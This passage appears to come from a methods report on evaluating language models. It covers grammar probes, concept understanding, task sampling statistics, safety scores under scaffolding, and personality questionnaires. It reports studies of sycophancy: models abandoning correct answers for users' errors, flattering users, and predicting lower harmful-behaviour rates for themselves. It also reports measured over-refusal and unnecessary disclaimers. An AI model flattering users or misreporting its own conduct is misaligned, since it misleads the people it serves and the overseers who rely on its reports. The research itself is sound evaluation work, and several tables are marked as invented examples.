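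*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for knowledge of grammar without asking the model a direct question or comparing matched pairs of sentences. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by adding, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English ranked a random correct Swedish sentence above a random faulty one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when sentences were ranked by the probability the model gave them. Across the models tested, the probes were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they were not just detecting how ordinary a sentence is. Information about grammaticality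 is evidently in the network, but a probe can't show whether the network uses it to answer a question.

Newer models have also caught up on direct questions. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) reports 80% accuracy for GPT-4 on four of the original points of grammar, compared with 76% for people. GPT-4 changed its answer between repetitions slightly more often than people did (12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6%).

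A tester has to decide whether "grammatical" means what speakers accept or what a theory allows. Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven sentences that critics had used to show models' errors, and people disagreed with the official answer on six of them. When prompted to respond as linguists who treat grammar as a system of formal rules, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each gave the official answer on five of the seven. Seven sentences is a very small sample.

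Much of the dispute disappears once researchers state which task each claim is based on. The models of 2022 and 2023 were poor at reporting whether a sentence was correct, although their predictions followed most of the rules. A publisher who wants a model to proofread should test its direct judgements, since proofreading requires them. A linguist studying what a network has learned from text has good reason to look at its probabilities as well, where the developer makes them available.

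### Defining a concept and then using it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can almost always recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that nobody should assume this of a model without testing it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

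Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were right. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when asked for a new example, and just as often when asked to edit one. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled the raw rate so that guessing would count as 100%.

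These tasks require more than understanding the concept. Rhyming requires knowing how words sound, and spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post requires working out the writer's motives. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than human scores on the same tasks.

In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, so it can't have been applying one mistaken definition consistently. It might still have recognised the concept well but had trouble producing examples. The rate was about 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason before answering. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their failure rates don't indicate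 how often current models fail.

### Changing the rules but not the logic

A model can also pass several tasks by memory if its training data contained familiar versions of them all. To check for this, a tester can change a rule but keep the reasoning the same. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, which has no digit 9 and writes nine as "10", the answer is 100. The method of adding and carrying is the same in both, but a model can't get the base-nine answer by recalling the base-ten one.

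Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind. GPT-4 and other models of the time did markedly worse under the changed rules, though often better than chance. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new rules, for example by asking which number comes next in base nine.

These results come from older models, so they aren't evidence about today's. Even for the older models, a lower score under the unfamiliar rule did not prove that a model had memorised the usual answers, because following an unfamiliar rule against habit is an extra demand. Most people would also calculate more slowly in base nine. Equal scores under both rules are easier to interpret, because memory of the usual answers can't produce them.

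### Fifty facts tested in three ways

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether a model knows the weekly closing days of 50 museums. The Louvre in Paris, for instance, closes on Tuesdays. The company tests each fact by recall, by recognition and by use in a plan, and adds a control:

- Recall: on which day does the Louvre close?
- Recognition: the same question with four days to choose from.
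- Plan: arrange a Monday and Tuesday in Paris, with the Louvre on one day and a river cruise on the other. The Louvre has to go on Monday.
- Control: the same planning request, with the closing day stated in the prompt.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, use a similar control in mathematics, posing problems with and without the name of the theorem needed to solve them. Here are some invented results for the museums:

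| Recall | Recognition | Plan | Control | Museums | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | 24 | The model knows the fact and uses it |
| right | right | wrong | right | 9 | It knows the fact but doesn't apply it unprompted |
| right | right | wrong | wrong | 4 | The planning itself is too demanding |
| wrong | right | wrong | right | 6 | It needs a cue to retrieve the fact, or guessed |
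| wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 5 | The knowledge is missing |
| wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 | A shortcut or luck produced the plan |

Guessing complicates some of these explanations. The model failed to recall 13 closing days, and with four options it would guess about three of them correctly, so perhaps half of the six in the fourth row are lucky guesses. The company can ask again with reordered options and different wrong days. It should also score museums that don't close on Mondays separately, because Monday is a common closing day and a model that always picks it would score well.

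For the two museums in the last row, the company can move the trip to Tuesday and Wednesday. The Louvre visit then has to be on Wednesday, so a model that always puts the most famous sight first will fail. The company can also state that the Louvre will close on Mondays this month instead of Tuesdays, and check whether the model changes the original plan.

The plans were right for only 26 of the 50 museums. Stating the closing day corrected 20 of the 24 failures, which suggests that most of them came from not knowing the closing day rather than from poor planning. The company should therefore give the model a list of closing days before looking for a better planner.

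## Sample tasks and estimate how far an average carries to a new one

The travel company chose tasks that all need the same facts, because it wanted to test one piece of knowledge. Other testers want to know how a model behaves across a wide range of work, most of which they will never test. Suppose a writing platform wants to know how often a model over-praises what users submit. It lists the few hundred kinds of work that users send in, draws eight at random and measures the rate of excessive praise on each. Here are some invented results:

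| Kind of work | Over-praised |
|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 10% |
| Program code | 16% |
| Translations | 21% |
| Laboratory reports | 25% |
| Cover letters | 32% |
| Business plans | 37% |
| Short stories | 44% |
| Poems | 55% |

The mean is 30%, and the standard deviation between tasks is 15 points.

### Why the tasks count as a sample

The 30% estimate depends on which tasks were on the platform's list. If the platform had tested only work that is easy to mark, it might have chosen mathematics and code and found a mean of 13%. No formula can correct for this afterwards, so the tester should write down the range of tasks first and then draw from it at random. Three closely related tasks, such as writing sonnets, limericks and haiku, add less information than three unrelated ones because their rates would probably be similar.

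A tester may instead decide that only these eight tasks matter. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, but the result doesn't apply to a ninth task. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly separate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy over a wider population of similar questions.

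Adding items to each task is no substitute for adding tasks. With *k* tasks and *n* items in each, the standard error of the mean is

SE = √[(*σ*²(task) + *σ*²(item)/*n*) / *k*]

where *σ*²(task) is the variance between the tasks' true rates and *σ*²(item) the variance between items within a task. More items reduce only the second term. At a rate of 30%, yes-or-no items have a variance of about 2,100 squared points (30 × 70). If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, eight tasks with 100 items each give a standard error of 5.5 points. A hundred times as many items would lower it only to 5.3. Sixteen tasks with 50 items each need no more runs than the original design and give 4.1.

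Scores often vary much more between tasks than they do from noise within a task. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on the same question-answering test in several languages, which we treat as separate tasks here. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, the combined standard deviation from resampling the questions and rerunning the model averaged only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

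Repeated runs can make results look more precise than they are in the same way. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model 15 problems and five attempts at each. Intervals calculated as if all the attempts were independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals calculated by resampling whole problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, also bases its main interval on the spread between its 100 problems and reports the variation between runs separately. Such benchmarks call each problem a task, but in this report's terms it is an item. Their intervals apply to another set of similar engineering problems and give no information about how the same model would translate a letter.

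### The mean of eight tasks and the rate on a ninth

With *s* for the observed standard deviation between tasks, the 95% interval for the mean over the whole list is

mean ± *t* · *s*/√*k*

For eight tasks, *t* is 2.365, which is larger than the usual 1.96 because eight values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The standard error is 15/√8, or 5.3 points, so the platform's estimate of the mean has a margin of error of about ±12.5 points.

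A prediction for one new task needs a wider interval:

mean ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*k*)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new task's own distance from the mean, and the 1/*k* for uncertainty about the mean. This gives 2.365 × 15 × 1.06, or about ±38 points. This range assumes that the ninth task comes from the same list, that the platform tests it with about as many items as each of the others, and that rates on the list are roughly normally distributed.

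The interval for the mean, 17.5% to 42.5%, is too narrow to predict the result on a new task, since four of the eight tested tasks lie outside it. Testing more tasks would narrow the interval for the mean much more than the interval for a new task. With 32 tasks and the same spread, the margin would be about ±5 points for the mean and about ±31 for a new task. Even with unlimited tasks, the margin for a new task would not fall below ±29. To predict more narrowly, the platform would have to use information about the new task, such as how closely it resembles poems.

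### Rates near 0 or 100%

The interval for the ninth task runs from −8% to 68%, and no rate can be negative. The usual remedy is to calculate on the logit scale, which replaces a rate *p* with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

On the logit scale, a rate of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2 and 1% becomes −4.6, and there is no lower or upper limit. The eight rates in the table have a mean logit of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The same prediction formula gives an interval of −2.91 to 1.01, which converts back to 5% to 73%. The interval is still very wide, but every value in it is a possible rate.

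If the model never over-praises on a task, that task's average has no finite logit. The tester can instead fit a logistic model to the individual outcomes, with a random effect for each task. This is a generalised linear mixed model, the type Keller and colleagues use.

### Comparing models with generalisability theory

If the platform wants to choose between models, it needs to know whether their order would stay the same on other tasks. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, splits the variance in scores by source. Here there are four:

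- Model: some models over-praise more than others across the whole range.
- Task: some tasks draw more praise from every model.
- Model-by-task: a model over-praises poems, say, more than its general level and the general level for poems would lead one to expect.
- Residual: the score changes when the tester repeats the measurement with other items or another run.

When every model takes the same tasks, a task that raises all their scores equally doesn't change the ranking. The task variance therefore drops out, and the generalisability coefficient for one measurement on each of *k* tasks is

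*G* = *σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + (*σ*²(model-by-task) + *σ*²(residual))/*k*]

Suppose the variance is 4 for models, 12 for model-by-task and 8 for the residual. With four tasks, *G* is 4/(4 + 20/4), or 0.44. With twelve tasks, it is 4/(4 + 20/12), or 0.71. Measuring each model three times on the original four tasks also takes twelve measurements per model, but *G* reaches only 0.52. Even unlimited repetition on four tasks would give no more than 0.57, because repetition averages out the residual but not the model-by-task variance.

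*G* is roughly the squared correlation between the models' observed averages and the averages they would have over the whole range. A *G* of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, and a *G* of 0.71 corresponds to 0.84. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) cites the usual thresholds of 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals. Its safety scale had a *G* of only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. A low *G* can therefore mean that the models are very similar, even when the test measures each of them accurately.

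A good ranking may also be of little use to a buyer who needs to know whether a model stays under a fixed limit, such as 10% over-praise. The choice of tasks then matters even if it affects all models equally, so the task variance is added to the error in the coefficient's denominator. If the task variance were 10 in the worked example, the coefficient for twelve tasks would fall from 0.71 to 0.62.

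Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show that repeated runs can mislead. In the simulation, language models rate learners' written requests, and repeated ratings by the same model with the same prompt agree almost perfectly, at about 0.93. When other prompts and models count as equally acceptable raters, *G* for a single rating is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. The simulation also shows that a variance is hard to estimate from few cases. With three rating models, the interval for the variance in their strictness runs from 0.02 to 4.14.

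### Breadth against length in agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to real leaderboards for agents. Its main data cover 29,923 runs of 54 models on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up work, calls tools or combines several answers. The benchmarks cover areas such as web browsing, customer service and programming, so each benchmark is closer to a task than to an item.

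Adding unlimited items of the same kind to a single benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.10. On the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The gain is small because some models work better with one scaffold than with another, and each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, so more items would only make the measurements of those same pairings more precise. Rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone, because an advantage due to the pairing then counts as a real difference between systems.

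Spreading a fixed number of items over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 items per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71 and would cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These figures are projections, but Hardy and colleagues also checked their estimates against four benchmarks they had left out. The estimates agreed with the model rankings on those benchmarks better than plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

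The best way to improve an estimate depends on which source of variance is largest, so adding benchmarks is not always the best choice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores on 141 safety items and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would help most there.

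### Safety scores across formats and scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores hold when developers put a model inside a scaffold. He used six models in their versions of February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The 2,617 items came from four benchmarks:

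- BBQ has questions about short passages that invite a social stereotype.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception.
- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that look harmful.
- The sycophancy benchmark has opinion questions from users who make their own views clear.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons step by step and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, the same model criticises its answer under another prompt and may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call that includes only that part, and then combines the results. After Gringras removed faulty records, 60,112 scored runs remained. He dropped all of Gemini's sycophancy answers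 because an older Gemini model had produced them.

Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Part of the map-reduce drop comes from losing the answer options when a question is split into separate calls. In a traced sample, half of the original questions contained options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the separate calls did. When Gringras restored the options on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

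The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. In another 14,400 runs, he compared direct answers with chains of four calls and made the review instructions in the chains progressively stricter. Strict checks for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ by 2 to 22 points for all six models, because they more often replied that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. On TruthfulQA, strict checks for misconceptions raised all six models' accuracy, by up to 19 points. Chains with minimal instructions changed BBQ scores by less than four points, so the number of calls can't explain the effect.

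In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 items both as multiple choice and as open questions. The experiment included two comparison tests, MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and a set of facts about AI.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
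| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |

Apart from the facts about AI, where ten items are too few to show much, the format made a difference of about 5 to 20 points. But the scoring changed with the format. A program read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while a judge model marked the open answers with different instructions for each benchmark, so the gap may come from the models' behaviour, the judge or both. Another model checked 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient marks, but marks from people who didn't know which model wrote each answer would be stronger evidence. Which model looks best also depends on the format and scoring. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in multiple choice (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus), while Opus did so most often in open answers (75.0%, compared with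 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

Scoring was also a problem on the refusal benchmark. Detecting refusals by keywords, as an earlier version of the paper did, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Map-reduce hardly changed the average score on the sycophancy benchmark, but it greatly changed two models' scores, in opposite directions on the same items. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's view.

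| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

With about 500 items per model, sampling error in one of these changes is about three points, so chance can't account for the two large ones. Gringras looked for a cause in the partial questions the models wrote for themselves. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in these questions on 50% of items and Llama 4 on 26%, and answers were more sycophantic on those items. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek did it more often (58%) and changed much less.

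The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. Scaffolds may still be harmful, because their share reflects an average effect in which two of the three scaffolds changed little and opposite movements cancelled out. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA alone varied by 47.5 points across the four ways of answering. The benchmark share partly reflects how differently the benchmarks define a safe answer, and it doesn't affect which model ranks higher. The shares that matter for ranking are 1.5% for lasting differences between models and 1.9% for differences that depend on the benchmark. The residual is 77.6%, mainly because each outcome is a single yes or no, which varies from item to item even when a model's overall rate is steady.

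### What so few models and benchmarks can show

To calculate *G*, Gringras treated both scaffolds and benchmarks as samples from wider ranges. He left out Gemini because of its missing answers, so the calculation rests on 80 averages: five models on four benchmarks, each answered in four ways. The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Other reasonable choices gave very different values:

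| Data used | *G* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.25 | 0.00–0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00–0.87 |
| Before the exclusion of faulty records | 0.00 | 0.00–0.75 |
| All six models, allowing for missing answers | 0.37 | 0.00–0.89 |

Having 60,112 runs doesn't make up for having only five models. Even if a tester knew the true averages of five randomly chosen models exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between models in general would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times it, assuming a normal distribution. The interval for *G* is therefore so wide that the average safety score could be useless for ranking models or very good at it. Gringras concludes that nobody should approve or reject a model based on such a score, which seems right while its reliability is unknown.

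He also projected a *G* of 0.51 for a larger design with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. Most of the improvement probably comes from the benchmarks. If they were the only source of error, tripling them would raise *G* to 0.50, and reaching 0.70 would take about 28 of them. But these projections treat the estimated variances as exact, so they are at least as uncertain as the 0.251.

The same limit applies to the effect of map-reduce. Its pooled drop of 7.3 points has a narrow interval (6.4 to 8.1), but that interval covers only these models and benchmarks. Among items that a model answered both with and without map-reduce, the score changed by −19.4 points on TruthfulQA, −8.3 on BBQ, +0.2 on sycophancy and +6.7 on the refusal benchmark. Applying the formula for a new task to these four changes gives a range from a 45-point drop to a 35-point rise on a fifth benchmark. The range is rough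 because Gringras didn't draw the benchmarks at random, but it is too wide to predict even the direction of the change.

A small study can disprove a general rule. Map-reduce changed sycophancy in opposite directions in Opus and Llama 4, which is enough to refute the claim that it makes every model more sycophantic, or every model less so. Two models are too few to show how common such reversals are. Someone who has already chosen one of these models would learn more from testing it on a sample of tasks from their own work.

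## Check whether questionnaires and trait names predict behaviour

The writing platform could average over eight kinds of work because it scored the same behaviour, excessive praise, in each. Testers often group different behaviours under one word, such as sycophancy for praise, agreement and giving way under pressure. Some skip the tasks and have the model fill in a questionnaire about itself, which takes much less work. These shortcuts work only if the trait's name corresponds to something in the model's behaviour.

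### Two traits measured in two ways

Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence that a trait's name is justified. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree much less. For example, scores on a new depression questionnaire should match the results of a clinician's interview about depression better than scores on an anxiety questionnaire.

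In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed putting all this evidence into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a tester measures flattery and caution in 50 models, using a questionnaire that each model fills in and people's ratings of its conversations. Here are some invented correlations across the 50 models:

| | Flattery, questionnaire | Caution, questionnaire | Flattery, conversations | Caution, conversations |
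|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, questionnaire | (0.93) | | | |
| Caution, questionnaire | 0.58 | (0.91) | | |
| Flattery, conversations | 0.12 | 0.09 | (0.80) | |
| Caution, conversations | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 | (0.84) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are when the tester repeats it. They are all high, so noise isn't the problem.

The correlations between two measures of the same trait are 0.12 for flattery and 0.10 for caution. These correlations test convergent validity and should be the highest numbers outside the brackets, but they are close to zero. The questionnaire's flattery score even predicts caution in conversations (0.15) slightly better than it predicts flattery.

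The highest correlation outside the brackets is 0.58, between flattery and caution on the same questionnaire. These are supposed to be different traits, so the correlation most likely comes from measuring both with the same questionnaire. For instance, a model that tends to pick high numbers would score high on both. With a sound questionnaire, the two same-trait correlations might be around 0.6 and all the others around 0.2.

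*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reports that models often agree with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". A model can also give incompatible answers when a question is asked in two different ways. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), a Claude Haiku model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year when asked for the highest tax it would accept. In a yes-or-no vote, it accepted $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income.

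*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to models that play users with assigned personalities. Measures of the same trait agreed reliably in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of tests also met both criteria for distinguishing the trait from others. Respectfulness passed every time, while intellectual curiosity often failed.

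The same kind of table works for a single model if the tester correlates scores across tasks or settings instead of across models. The result then applies only to that model.

### Personality questionnaires and what models do

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. It used the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire about self-regulation. The answers suggested that the models had personalities. Models trained to follow instructions answered more consistently than the base models, and their trait scores correlated much as people's do.

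The researchers then gave 12 of these trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- Social bias: it matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names from two social groups.
- Honesty: it answers factual questions, states its confidence and later states it again. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy and another compares the two statements of confidence.
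- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it changes its answer to match.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in studies of people, such as more conformity with more agreeableness, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, only Qwen3 235B matched the human direction reliably more often than chance, at 82%.

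The analysis tested these links within each model, by checking whether runs with higher agreeableness scores also showed more conformity. The runs differed only in the system prompt, the randomness setting and chance, so a model with a very stable character would give nearly the same answers each time, and there would be little variation to correlate.

A further experiment is more convincing because it changed the self-reports substantially. Telling models to play an agreeable character sharply raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy may also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which had small models play many characters, found correlations of 0.80 in Granite 3.3 2B and −0.29 in Yi 6B, and almost none in Qwen 3 0.6B.

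### Asking about a specific behaviour

The Big Five may be the wrong questionnaire for predicting behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. They cite Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) for the claim that correlations between the two rarely exceed about 0.20. If so, a weak correlation between a language model's trait scores and its behaviour is not much evidence of a defect specific to language models.

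They therefore compared the Big Five with questions about the behaviour itself. For example, a statement might be about intending to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

Eleven models answered the questions and did four tasks like those in the earlier study, either in one conversation, with their answers still in the prompt, or in two separate conversations. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The last column of the table compares a model's behaviour after the questionnaire with its behaviour in a conversation without it.

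| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted honesty and sycophancy about as well as people's intentions predict their actions, or better. The Big Five never exceeded 0.07 in predicting honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking.

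In separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The models still described themselves similarly (the two sets of self-reports correlated at 0.59), so the change was mainly in their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to follow that policy while the questions are still in its prompt.

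Three models were generally most sycophantic after the questionnaire in the settings where they were least sycophantic without it. The correlation between sycophantic behaviour with and without the questionnaire was −0.96 for Qwen3 235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. These correlations show only that the order of the settings nearly reversed, which even small changes in the rates of sycophancy could produce.

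For implicit bias, a firmer stated intention to avoid stereotypes consistently correlated with more stereotyped associations, so an auditor who trusted the statements would misjudge the bias.

Questionnaires therefore predicted behaviour only when the questions were about the specific behaviour and either the answers were still in the prompt or the behaviour depended little on the conversation. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire before asking for help, so a result from one shared conversation is weak evidence about ordinary use. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the one model that had beaten chance in the 2025 study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

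A tester can save effort by first checking whether the behaviour repeats across fresh conversations, because no questionnaire can predict behaviour that doesn't repeat.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Questions designed for people may miss how language models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each question 30 times. The answers to 100 of the questions fell into five groups, which became the traits in the table below. Each trait had excellent internal reliability, at 0.93 or higher.

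Each model also responded five times to 20 everyday prompts. Three judge models rated all 2,500 responses on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations in the table are between models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
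| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People and judge models largely agreed on which models were more guarded, but the self-reports matched neither group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average.

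Verbosity came closest to working. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate, and the highest correlation to expect is

*r*(max) = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

People's ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, about 71% of that maximum, but with only 25 models, its interval still includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

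The responsiveness result shows a risk of using judge models to check a questionnaire. The self-reports matched the judge models' ratings fairly well, so a tester without human ratings would probably have accepted the scale.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can still help someone choose between models, because differences in self-report across their 11 models were associated with differences in behaviour. Contreras found little support for this across 25 models, except perhaps for verbosity. The two studies used different questions and tasks, so anyone choosing a model this way would need to check whether their particular questionnaire predicts behaviour. The form of the question also matters. When Contreras asked about the same habits directly and through short scenarios, the two resulting rankings of the models were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07).

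In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show a behaviour under different conditions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each exam subject. When the models had only a description, their predictions correlated with the measured rates at just 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they used the same information to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". The models' answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants more than knowledge of themselves. The answers were also flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general.

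The results are somewhat better in *AgentHabit* (2026), where 14 models identified their own most common behaviour on everyday agent tasks 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Their self-reports are still too unreliable to replace a test of the behaviour.

### Several behaviours under the name of sycophancy

Measuring behaviour directly avoids the problems of self-report, but a tester can still give one name to behaviours that don't belong together. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. Forty-four dealt with giving up a correct answer in favour of a user's error, 30 with adopting the user's opinions and 12 with praising the user's abilities or work. Some papers covered more than one.

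The team also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. They generally included open flattery but were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

These differences can change which model looks worst. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to a user's objections, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested. Gemini ranked least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation and reluctance to challenge the user in personal advice. The two papers may have tested different versions of Gemini and compared it with different models, so results from the same models are more informative.

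In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on three open models at several stages of training, along with a third test of agreement with users' opinions. The table shows the change in percentage points between the end of instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to answer requests, and the finished model.

| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Agrees with the user's opinion | Validates the user in advice |
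|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

All three behaviours increased in OLMo, so they can change in the same direction. Tülu, however, became better at defending correct answers but more inclined to agree with opinions. Its three changes average to a rise of one point, which would hide both of the larger changes.

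Across models, scores on Syco-bench's four tests were also mostly weakly related. The tests range from taking the user's side in an argument to playing along with delusions. Its creators note that they may measure separate aspects of sycophancy, or that some may be poor tests of it. Weak relationships are common among behavioural tests in general. The average rank correlation among 33 alignment evaluations in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) was only 0.107.

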